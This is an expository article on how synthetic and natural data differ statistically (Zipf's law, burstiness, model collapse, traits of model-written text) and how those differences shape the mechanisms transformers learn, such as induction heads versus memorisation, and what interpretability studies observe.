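# Generative models on synthetic and real-world data: how the data distribution changes what happens inside them

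## What synthetic and real data are, and how they differ

Generative models are machine-learning systems that learn patterns from a large collection of examples and use them to produce new text, images or other data. The best known are large language models, which generate text. Interpretability research tries to explain how a generative model produces its output by identifying what information it contains at each step and what each of its parts does.

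Much of that research uses synthetic data, which people make for a purpose with rules, templates or another model. For example, researchers have studied small models that learned a board game from randomly generated moves, and large models given hundreds of variants of one sentence. Publicly used language models were trained largely on naturalistic data, which record what people wrote or did, such as web pages, books, program code and conversations.

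Synthetic data lets researchers know which rule produced each example, change one thing at a time, and check a proposed explanation against the right answer. That explanation may not hold for a model of ordinary text, which learned from different data and may use different mechanisms. Even if the mechanisms are the same, the examples the researcher chose may show only part of them.

### The models, and the tools for looking inside them

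Language models work by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the tokens that did come next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

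Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the stack are called activations. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. At the second "Smith" in an article, a head might copy information about the word that followed the first "Smith". Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. The units of this network are called neurons.

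A circuit is a set of components that a researcher claims carry out one task together. The evidence for a circuit usually includes ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or its average, and measures how much the model's predictions worsen.

Other tools read the activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If a probe works, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features seem to match something a person can name, such as legal language or mentions of a particular city.

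Researchers often score probes and other classifiers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC depends on the positives and negatives used to compute it, so the same probe could score 0.99 on tidy template sentences and much less on forum posts.

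### Four kinds of synthetic data

Rule-generated data come from a program that follows a formal rule. A typical example is a program that plays random legal moves in the board game Othello and records each game as a sequence of squares. Researchers can compute the true state of the board after every move, but they can't compute an equivalent state for a newspaper article.

Researchers make template data by filling the slots of a fixed sentence frame with interchangeable words. The frame "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [thing] to" can produce thousands of prompts. Each prompt uses natural words and reads more or less like a natural sentence, but the set as a whole is not natural, because every prompt has the same grammar and nearly the same length, and the important words are always in the same positions. This regularity makes prompts easy to compare, since two of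 them can differ in a single name.

Another language model can also write the data. Researchers have asked models to write children's stories with a small vocabulary, test scenarios, and comments users might leave under a post. Such text is fluent and varied on the surface, and nobody has written down the rule that produces it.

Semi-synthetic data combine artificial and natural parts. Suppose a researcher invents a woman called Elna Torvik, trains an existing model further on the sentence "Elna Torvik was born in Lisbon", and then asks the model which country she was born in. To answer correctly, the model must combine the invented birthplace with the fact, learned from ordinary text, that Lisbon is in Portugal.

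The labels "synthetic" and "real" describe where data come from, not how realistic they are. Othello games made of random legal moves follow the same rules as recorded games between strong players, but they reach quite different positions. Real-world data can also include synthetic text, because the web now contains a good deal of unlabeled model-written text.

### What natural text looks like in numbers

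Several statistical regularities of natural language have long been well documented. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) lists Zipf's law for word frequencies, a related law for vocabulary growth, and correlations between words far apart in a text.

Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. With an exponent of 1, the second commonest word is half as frequent as the commonest and the tenth commonest a tenth as frequent. For a vocabulary of 50,000 word types the shares must add up to one, which gives

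share of the word at rank r = (1/r) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000).

The sum in the second bracket is about 11.4, so the most common type accounts for about 8.8% of all tokens and the type at rank 10,000 for about 0.00088%. The roughly 170 most common types make up half of the text. In a synthetic dataset that draws its symbols evenly from the same vocabulary, each symbol would make up 0.002% of the tokens, so none would be very common or very rare.

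A word's frequency measures how often it occurs but not where in a text. If words occurred independently, the 10,000th most common word would have just under a 0.9% chance of appearing in the next 1,000 tokens, whether or not it had just appeared.

This is badly wrong for real documents. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church split Associated Press news stories into halves and measured how often a word appeared in the second half, first across all stories and then only in those whose first half also contained it. In 1990, "Noriega", the surname of Panama's former ruler, appeared in 0.79% of second halves, close to the figure for the rare word above. Among stories with the name in the first half, the figure was 71%, a ninetyfold increase. Half a news story is a different unit from 1,000 tokens, so the two calculations are not strictly comparable, but independence predicts almost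 no increase in either unit.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the word, as these figures from Church for the 1990 stories show:

| Word | Share of all second halves with the word | Share when the first half has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" is much more likely to recur in a story once it has appeared. Frequency cannot explain this difference. Words tied to a story's topic recur much more than words that fit any topic.

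This tendency of an item to recur soon after it has appeared is called burstiness. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured it through the gaps between successive uses of a word, in about 200 million words from an internet discussion group on evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" each appeared once every 820 words on average. If words occurred independently, the gaps would follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of a gap longer than τ words would be e^(−τ/820). The measured gaps instead fitted a stretched exponential, e^(−aτ^β), where a smaller β means stronger clustering and β = 1 is the independent case. The fitted β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also".

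If words occurred independently, a word of this frequency would have an 11% chance of returning within 100 words. The fitted curves give about 16% for "also" and about 43% for "theory". The curve for "theory" also predicts more long gaps, with about 3% exceeding 5,000 words, compared with 0.2% under independence. Across the 2,128 words that Altmann and colleagues examined, names of people and places tended to be the burstiest and logical words such as "hence" the least bursty.

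Shuffling all the words of a corpus would preserve their frequencies but destroy the way words cluster. Likewise, an artificial corpus built by drawing words independently from a Zipfian distribution reproduces the frequency pattern of natural text but not its clustering.

Natural text also has structure over longer stretches. In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) used PaLM 2, a large language model, to compute how surprising each token is given the preceding text (the negative logarithm of its probability). They then kept a running total of how far each token's surprise was above or below the average, and measured how fast the range of this total grows with the length of the passage. For independent values, the range grows as the length to the power 0.5. This exponent is called the Hurst parameter, and a value above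 0.5 indicates that the level of surprise in one stretch carries over to distant ones.

In seven collections of natural text and program code, the exponent was between 0.65 and 0.79. A passage a hundred times longer has a range ten times wider at an exponent of 0.5 and about 25 times wider at 0.7. The eighth collection, DM-Mathematics, is a set of school-style exercises generated by a program, and its exponent was 0.50. This lower value may come from the format of the documents rather than from the use of rules to generate them. Each document is a string of separate questions, and a schoolteacher's list of unrelated exercises might well have a similar exponent.

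Another difference, harder to express as a single number, is how much a symbol's meaning depends on context. In many synthetic tasks, a symbol means the same thing in every example. In ordinary text, "bank" has several senses, "Jordan" may be a country or a basketball player, and "she" or "the defendant" refers to a different person in almost every document, so their meaning depends on the surrounding words. Other synthetic tasks reassign every label in each prompt, which natural language does not do either.

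Natural corpora are also more diverse than template-generated datasets, because they mix many genres while a template set amounts to a single, very narrow one. Church plotted the word "said" across the 500 documents of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. Some press and fiction documents contained it more than 15 times, while some scholarly ones hardly contained it at all.

Web text also contains noise, such as typing errors, duplicated pages, leftover formatting code, jokes and false statements. A rule-generated dataset has none of this unless somebody adds it, usually by corrupting a fixed share of examples at random. The resulting errors seldom repeat, whereas a popular misconception appears on thousands of web pages in nearly the same words, so a model can learn it as it would learn a fact.

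### Text that models write

Model-generated data do not reproduce rare cases faithfully, because the model learns from a finite sample. The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model.

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because the sample's own mean is the point that makes this average smallest, the fitted variance is on average slightly lower than the true one. For a sample of n numbers, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 99% for n = 100 (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*). If we then discard the data, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted Gaussian, and fit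 again, the expected variance is again multiplied by 0.99. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

The tails suffer most. In the original distribution about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 37% of the variance, and supposing that the mean has not moved, fewer than one in a million would lie that far out. (In fact the mean wanders too, since each round inherits the sampling error of the last.)

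Words disappear in a similar way. If a word occurs once in a sample of n tokens, and a program draws n new tokens according to the observed frequencies, the chance that the new sample lacks the word is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The word then can't return, because each later sample is drawn from the one before it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a symbol with λ copies in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For 100 rounds, this lower bound is over 99% for a symbol with 500 copies but only about 1% for a symbol with one copy. Under a Zipfian distribution, a large part of the vocabulary occurs only once.

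This decline is called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces it to the randomness that each round of sampling adds, and finds that drawing a larger sample every round slows it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) tested a range of model sizes and architectures, and found that performance degraded when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but collapse did not occur when the output accumulated alongside the original data.

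Turgeman and Tirer make this exact for the Gaussian case. If the original n real samples and all later samples stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) times its true value, which is 98% for n = 100, even when every later sample comes from the fitted model. For the estimate to converge to the truth, however, new real data must keep arriving. Each round's new real data makes up some share of the whole pool, and the estimate converges if and only if the sum of these shares over all rounds grows without limit. Any constant positive fraction of real data in the new batches satisfies this condition, however small, and nobody needs to know which samples are real. Convergence becomes very slow once generated samples dominate the batches.

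These results concern many rounds of refitting, but a typical interpretability study uses text generated once by one model. In the Gaussian example, one round reduces the variance by 1%. Real model text differs from human text by more than that, and repeated sampling is not the main reason. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) compares over 240,000 generated articles with their human originals. Large models trained only to predict the next token, and sampled without altering their predicted probabilities, produced text about as predictable on average as human text. Models further trained to follow instructions produced more predictable text. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from that later training and from sampling settings that favour likely tokens.

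Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared eight million tokens of human text with eight million from a variety of models. The human text had 122,758 distinct words, and the model text had 46,260. Of all four-word sequences, 89% were distinct in the human text and 69% in the model text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the model text. The two collections were not matched by topic, and if the prompts covered a limited range of subjects, that alone would narrow the models' vocabulary.

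The difference is smaller in a more closely matched comparison. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) uses a corpus in which people and ChatGPT answer the same questions. Vocabulary grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.539 for people and 0.522 for the model. If the two curves started from the same level, the human vocabulary would be about 1.3 times as large as the model's at eight million tokens, compared with 2.7 times in Massaro's counts. Both studies find that word frequency falls more steeply with rank in model text, so the direction of the difference looks secure, though its size still seems uncertain.

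Although model-written texts resemble one another as a group, each tends to repeat itself less than a human text does. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports that 120 model-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than 240 human ones, and far fewer repetitions of a word close to its last use (an average score of 6.87 against 16.39). This is a warning for anyone who wants realistic training data, because it suggests that model text may lack the burstiness of human writing.

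Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, measured how regular texts are with gzip, a file-compression program that shortens text by exploiting repeated strings. For documents of about 480 words, text from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models compressed further than human text on the same prompts, and the difference widened after about 20 sentences. A classifier that used compression and a few word statistics separated human from model text with 93% accuracy, though it recognised the human texts less reliably than the model texts. In short social-media posts, the compression gap narrowed and even reversed slightly.

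The long-range structure of model text is also less stable. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner found that its exponents vary widely with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, while those of natural text stay within a narrow range. The models they used, including Gemini 1.0 Pro, are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

Synthetic text also differs from human text in grammar. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which instruction-trained models used present participial clauses ("looking at the sky, she…") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives at one and a half to two times the human rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds the same two patterns in nearly every genre and model it tests. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model's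 help had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone.

Such differences can mislead a researcher about whether a method works. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua tried to train a model to imitate the comments of real Reddit users. They used the same training procedure on 10,000 model-written comments and on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding the model for similarity to the reference comment. The reward climbed steadily on the model-written comments and barely moved on the real ones. The model-written comments all fell in a narrow band of high probability, while real users also mocked the poster, wrote in different emotional tones or analysed why Reddit was becoming political. Anyone who had looked only at the results on synthetic data would have concluded that the method worked, though this is an informal report of one project.

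### Why the training data can change the mechanism

These differences between synthetic and real data affect what happens inside a model because of what training does and does not reward.

Training minimises the average loss over the training data, which is the sum over all inputs x of D(x) · loss(x), where D(x) is the share of x in the data. An input that never occurs has D(x) = 0 and contributes nothing. Two mechanisms that give the same predictions on every training input therefore have the same average loss, even if they give different predictions elsewhere, so the loss does not determine which one the model learns. That depends on other factors, such as the model's architecture, its random starting weights, and how easily the training algorithm finds each solution.

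Suppose that in some corpus the token A is always followed by B. A model can store this pair in its weights and produce B after every A, which is in-weights learning. Alternatively, it can find the previous A in the text and copy the token that followed it, which is a simple form of in-context learning. The two methods do equally well whenever A has already appeared in the document. At the first A there is nothing to copy, so memorisation has a slight advantage, and a model that has memorised the pair gains nothing by also learning to copy.

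Now suppose A's partner is one of ten equally likely tokens, and that it changes between documents but stays fixed within each one. A memorised guess can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the ten candidates, which gives a loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per occurrence, or about 17 bits if A occurs five times. With copying, the loss is 3.3 bits at the first occurrence and close to zero at the other four. Only copying works here, so training strongly favours it.

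The example depends on both properties of natural text described earlier. A's partner has to vary, which corresponds to changing meanings, and A has to recur within the same document, which is burstiness. If A occurred only once per document, copying would never help. Training experiments have found that burstier data favour in-context learning.

On real data, two mechanisms usually disagree on a few rare inputs, and training favours one over the other only in proportion to how often those inputs occur. A mechanism that fails on one input in a million adds very little to the average loss and can persist through a long training run. A Zipfian distribution contains many such rare inputs, so a model of natural text could plausibly learn a mixture of memorised answers for common cases and something more general for the rest. A model trained on uniform, noise-free data is less likely to develop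 such a mixture.

In the same example, the choice of test inputs can hide the difference between the two models. If a prompt contains A B early on and ends with A, the memorising model and the copying model both predict B, so a researcher who uses only such prompts cannot tell them apart. A prompt that contains A C early on and ends with A distinguishes them, because the memorising model still predicts B while the copying model predicts C.

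### Four places where a distribution enters a study

The data distribution affects a study of a model's internals through the training data, the inputs examined, the data used to fit the analysis tool, and the baseline chosen for ablation. Only the training data can change the model itself, while the other choices change what the researcher sees.

The inputs researchers choose determine which behaviour they need to explain. A circuit that accounts for a model's answers on one narrow template may be only part of what the model uses on ordinary text. A neuron that responds to dates in news articles may respond to something else in program code that the researcher never examined.

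The data used to fit probes and SAEs matters because both learn from it. If a probe for whether a statement is true is fitted to template sentences, and most of the false ones contain "not", it can reach a high AUROC by detecting negation. It would then fail on natural text, where true sentences often contain "not". An SAE has a limited number of features, and it learns them for whatever is frequent in the text used to fit it. If that text contains little chemistry, the SAE will have few features for chemistry, even when the model represents the subject in detail.

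The ablation baseline is the easiest of the four to overlook. A researcher who replaces a component's output with its average must choose which inputs to average over. Suppose a component signals that a sentence is about giving, and every prompt in the set comes from a template about giving. The average then contains the signal, so ablation leaves it in place and the component appears to contribute nothing. Averaging over general web text instead removes most of the signal, and the same component looks important. Replacing the output with zero requires no dataset, but it may put the model in a state that no real input produces. Some of the damage would then come from that unusual state rather than from losing the component's information.

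## Training experiments that change one property of the data

Researchers can test whether a property of the data affects which mechanism a model learns by writing a program to generate the training sequences. They change one statistic, such as how often an item recurs within a sequence (burstiness), and keep the architecture, loss and training procedure fixed. They then test the trained networks on sequences where two mechanisms give different answers. They cannot change one property alone in web text, because removing burstiness from a corpus would also change its topics and vocabulary.

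### The Omniglot experiments

Chan, Santoro and colleagues began this line of work with *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They suspected that the training data explains why large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, even though their training isn't designed to teach this. In ordinary supervised training, each item keeps its label, so a network can memorise the labels. In training designed for learning from few examples, researchers reshuffle the labels in every sequence, so memorising them is useless. Natural language lies between the two, since words mostly keep their meanings, but many are rare and tend to appear in clusters.

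The experiments use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. A character has the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight images. Another character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by choosing the most frequent label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are chosen at random, and the query's character is rarely among the eight.

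A network can therefore solve a bursty sequence either by recalling the character's label (in-weights learning) or by copying it from the context (in-context learning). Success on these sequences does not show which method the network learned, so Chan and colleagues used two tests to find out.

The in-context test uses two characters that never occurred in training, with four images of each. A program randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence, so the network cannot rely on labels it learned in training. The test compares only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing is right half the time. The in-weights test uses nine different characters from the training set, with their usual labels. The query's character is not among the eight in the context, so the network cannot copy its label from there, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

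In a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters, a larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of sequences bursty, had the same two effects. The network with 1,600 characters memorised much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each character, so in-weights learning weakened not only because each character appeared less often.

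Chan and colleagues then made 12,800 classes by rotating and mirroring the images, and in-context learning improved again. This step changed more than the number of classes, because some characters look the same after a rotation. Nearly identical images can therefore have different labels, which could itself favour in-context learning.

They also tested that possibility separately by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they chose one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout, much as a word with several senses usually has only one of them within a document. The more labels a character had, the stronger in-context learning became.

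Variation within a class also helped, which was a surprise. The experiment compared a single fixed image per character, the same image with random pixel noise, and all 20 drawings. Variation made copying harder, because the network had to recognise two different drawings as the same character, but it made memorisation harder still.

In all these experiments, every character was equally common, and no network did well on both tests. Large language models can both learn in context and recall what they memorised in training, so Chan and colleagues drew the 12,800 classes from Zipfian distributions with different exponents. With an exponent of 0, where all classes are equally common, the network learned only in context. With a high exponent, it memorised the ten most common classes and lost in-context learning. With an exponent of 1, it did well on both tests.

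A possible explanation is that an exponent of 1 makes a few classes frequent enough to memorise but leaves most of the data to classes too rare to memorise. The ten most common of the 12,800 classes make up 29% of the draws at that exponent, compared with 0.08% at an exponent of 0 and 94% at an exponent of 2. In the in-weights test, accuracy on the rarer classes stayed at chance for every exponent.

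Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on the training setup. The network's in-context accuracy at this exponent depends partly on the scoring method. When they counted its scores for all labels, not only for 0 and 1, its accuracy was still above chance but lower, because it often chose a label that did not appear in the sequence.

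The data alone were not enough to produce in-context learning. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier item through attention. Chan and colleagues trained two types of recurrent network on the same sequences, with 15 combinations of training settings for each type and depth. None rose above chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks did not memorise better than the transformers, so a stronger preference for memorisation does not explain their failure.

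### The circuit behind in-context learning

Chan and colleagues measured what the networks did, not how. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, simplified the task until the mechanism became visible. He replaced the images with random vectors. An item of class k is

x = (μₖ + εη) ÷ √(1 + ε²),

where μₖ is a fixed vector for the class, η is fresh noise, and ε sets the variation within the class. The network has only two attention layers, with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Burstiness, the number of classes, within-class variation and the Zipf exponent all had much the same effects as in the Omniglot experiments. These effects therefore require neither images nor a deep transformer.

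In-context learning appeared abruptly in this network, when an induction head formed. An induction head is a circuit that predicts B after "A B … A" by copying. Here it works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it.
2. The first layer copies that item into the label's activations, in a part that does not hold the label itself.
3. In the second layer, the query attends to the label whose stored item matches the query.
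4. The second layer copies this label to the query's position, where the classifier reads it.

Before the jump, the network improved slowly by choosing at random among the labels in the context. With 32 labels in total and eight in the context, this raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. During this phase the query also began to attend more to labels in general, which might have been a necessary step towards the full circuit.

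Reddy tested this idea in a reduced model with three attention parameters. He fixed the parameter for general attention to labels at zero, and the jump still occurred. The other two parameters set how strongly each token attends to the previous one and how strongly the query attends to a matching item. These two and the classifier were enough to reproduce all the effects of the data.

Reddy suggests that memorisation and the induction head develop independently, and that the faster one removes most of the loss that the slower one could learn from. More classes and more variation slow memorisation, while more copies in the context make the induction head form faster. At a Zipf exponent of 1, the network memorises the common classes early, but the rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to form. The loss is then close to zero for every class, and memorisation stops.

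### In-context learning can fade

An induction head may not last even if it solves every training sequence, contrary to this account. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the 12-layer Omniglot network only on bursty sequences, for up to 50 million steps instead of the original 500,000. In-context learning peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling.

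The decline is surprising because the answer was in the context of every training sequence, so copying could always solve the task. A decline is easier to understand when some sequences are non-bursty, because copying fails on those and only memorisation can bring the loss to zero. Reddy's networks always ended up memorising in that case.

Singh and colleagues conjecture that memorisation eventually replaces in-context learning because attention is never perfectly selective. The query always gives a little weight to the wrong items, so the copied answer remains slightly uncertain, and a memorised answer can reach a lower loss. Two results fit this conjecture. In their experiments, adding drawings of each character raised the peak of in-context learning but made the decline steeper. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), when the query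 exactly matched an item in the context, the long-run preference for an in-weights strategy disappeared and in-context learning persisted. Variation within a class therefore seems to help in-context learning form and later help displace it. The original runs were too short to show the later effect.

The number of classes also mattered, even with the amount of data held fixed. Singh and colleagues compared 12,800 classes of 20 images with 1,600 classes of 160 images, each totaling 256,000 image-label pairs. With more classes, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the rise of in-context learning and made its decline gradual, while an exponent of 2 prevented it from appearing.

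Wider networks, which have longer lists of activations for each token, kept in-context learning for longer. But width gave no consistent advantage when the training task could be solved only in context. Singh and colleagues infer that extra width reduces competition for space in the activations between in-context learning and recall of answers stored in the weights.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept in-context learning from declining for the length of the training runs, but left little or no in-weights learning. Of the methods tried, only stopping training at the right moment effectively preserved both. The coexistence that Chan and colleagues observed at an exponent of 1 may therefore disappear with further training.

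None of these networks was a language model. As a partial test, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with clusters of token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. In-context learning faded again, and sooner than with images. However, the sequences still consisted of items and labels. The authors suggest that the large vocabulary and Zipfian skew of real text may postpone any similar decline in language models.

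### The number of tasks

The Omniglot experiments vary the number of classes within one kind of task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) instead varies the number of tasks. Each task is a hidden vector w, drawn during training from a fixed set of M vectors. Each sequence lists inputs x with their outputs y = w·x plus noise, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. Because the set is fixed, a network could either memorise it or learn to estimate any w from the examples.

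The best possible predictor for the training data memorises the set. It weights each known task by how well that task fits the examples so far, and it uses the average

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. On a new task, this predictor can only return a mixture of old ones. A predictor that allows for any w can solve new tasks, but it does slightly worse on the training tasks because it ignores the fact that there are only M of them.

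When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor's errors on those tasks and failed on new ones. It could solve new tasks when trained on more than roughly 2^11.5 (about 2,900) tasks, and it then learned much as it would with an unlimited supply.

Scarce data for each task does not seem to explain this. The experiment kept the total at 128 million sequences, so at the threshold the network still trained on about 44,000 sequences per task. Training four times as long gave similar learning curves. Above the threshold, the network solves new tasks because it falls short of the best predictor for its own training data. A researcher who assumed that training finds the lowest possible loss would therefore predict the wrong mechanism. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes this kind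 of switch to the different speeds at which networks learn the two solutions, as Reddy does for his task.

The threshold is hard to apply to language because web text isn't divided into tasks. The number of tasks would depend heavily on decisions such as whether to treat two summaries of news stories as one task or two.

### A theory of the competition

The experiments so far show the direction of each property's effect, but not its size. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive formulas for the size of some of these effects. They study tasks in which the next token depends on a few short blocks of earlier tokens. In the simplest case, the blocks are pairs, and the network has to continue "k m, a b, r s, a" with "b". Other tasks in this class require the network to match longer phrases or chain several lookups.

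To make the data more like language, the vocabulary is divided into common tokens, each with a usual partner, and rare tokens, which get new vectors in every sequence so that the network cannot memorise them. Three numbers describe the data: the share of rare tokens (f_r), the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner (f_v), and the average number of times a pair appears in the context (b).

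The "invariant" in the title refers to a small set of weight patterns. A network that starts in this set stays in it throughout training. This follows from symmetries in the data: the probability of a sequence stays the same if the common tokens are swapped with one another, keeping partners together, or if the blocks are moved to other positions. If the weights have these symmetries, so does the average gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the weights.

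For a network with two single-head attention layers, this set has 28 dimensions. Four belong to the first layer, 16 to the second and eight to the output. Each dimension has a plain meaning, such as "attend to the previous position".

In the experiments, learning was concentrated in four of the 28 directions. Three of them make up an induction head, and the fourth stores the usual partners. When Musat and colleagues let the network change only in these four directions, it learned in nearly the same way as an unrestricted network.

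Memorisation came first, because a single direction is enough for it. Once memorisation is strong, the average gradient on the induction head shrinks to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

of its former size, apart from a small error. This fraction is the share of queries that memorised partners cannot answer. With 10% rare tokens and unusual partners in 5% of the remaining cases, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the induction head receives about a seventh of the training signal it would otherwise get. Without rare tokens or unusual partners the fraction is zero, and the network has almost no reason to learn copying.

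Burstiness has the opposite effect. When irrelevant pairs far outnumber relevant ones in the context, the gradient on the induction head is proportional to b, the number of copies of the relevant pair. The formulas match the direction of the Omniglot results for rare classes, changing labels and burstiness.

The order of events differs from the one Singh and colleagues observed, where in-context learning came first and memorisation replaced it. This is probably because memorisation is unusually easy here. The tokens have fixed, clearly separated vectors, whereas the Omniglot network had to learn to recognise 1,600 handwritten characters. If so, which mechanism appears first depends on how hard the items are to memorise, which varies from word to word in natural text.

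The circuit depends on the starting weights as well as the data. In a network with three layers, an induction head can use any two of them, and Musat and colleagues found that the starting weights determined which two it used. Small changes in these weights could change the pair, and a large starting weight sometimes favoured a circuit it was not part of. Two models trained on identical data could therefore copy in the same way but with heads in different layers.

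The theory makes strong assumptions. Its main proof covers networks without feed-forward layers, in which the token vectors and the part of each head that determines what it copies are fixed. It uses the average gradient over all possible data, while real training uses small random batches. It proves only that weights already inside the 28-dimensional set stay there. Experiments, rather than the proof, show that ordinary networks move towards the set during training.

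### From generated sequences to language

These experiments hold everything else fixed, so they can show that burstiness or a long tail of rare classes is enough to produce in-context learning in a particular setting. They don't establish that the same property produced it in large language models, because ordinary text contains many other regularities that might make copying useful. Two studies address that question more directly by rearranging real data.

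In *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos that annotators described in English. Each training example contained 16 clips with descriptions and one clip for the model to describe. In the bursty data, half of the 16 clips showed the same kind of action as the clip to be described, and the other half involved the same kind of object. Models trained on these data gave better descriptions as the prompt included more examples. For models trained on randomly chosen clips, the improvement levelled off or reversed after four examples.

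Training on only the 100 most common actions also weakened in-context learning noticeably, while using the top 500 weakened it only slightly. Replacing varied verbs and nouns with standard ones, which made meanings more uniform, had a smaller effect than removing burstiness or the long tail.

The order of importance is less certain than the results suggest. Restricting the data to 100 actions removes variety as well as skew, so this experiment is closer to changing the class count than to changing the Zipf exponent. All the test prompts were bursty, which favored the models trained on bursty data because the format was familiar to them. The models also contained a frozen language model pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment tests how in-context learning extends to video rather than how it first arises.

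Developers usually train language models on sequences of fixed length, which they fill by joining documents end to end, and the model can attend to an earlier document even if it is unrelated to the current one. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the same 150 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and changed only how the documents shared a sequence.

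MixChunk joins random documents. UniChunk joins random documents from one source, such as Wikipedia. BM25Chunk uses a keyword search to join similar documents. IntraDoc lets the model attend only to the current document.

Zhao and colleagues measured burstiness by fitting a Zipf coefficient to the word frequencies within each sequence. If a sequence stays on one topic, more of its words occur several times, so frequency falls less steeply with rank and the coefficient is lower. This coefficient differs from the exponent that Chan and colleagues varied, which describes how common each class is across the whole dataset. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for sequences of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. In-context accuracy is an average over seven text-classification tasks, and the last column is the percentage of factual questions that the model answered correctly without a source text.

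| Sequence length | Method | Zipf coefficient | In-context accuracy (%) | Factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | MixChunk | 2.122 | 63.54 | 10.33 |
| 2,048 | UniChunk | 2.119 | 65.02 | 11.12 |
| 2,048 | BM25Chunk | 2.107 | 70.91 | 11.34 |
| 2,048 | IntraDoc | 2.119 | 70.52 | 11.60 |
| 8,192 | MixChunk | 1.976 | 62.43 | 7.99 |
| 8,192 | UniChunk | 1.951 | 65.96 | 7.92 |
| 8,192 | BM25Chunk | 1.925 | 69.47 | 8.23 |
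| 8,192 | IntraDoc | 1.952 | 71.23 | 10.99 |

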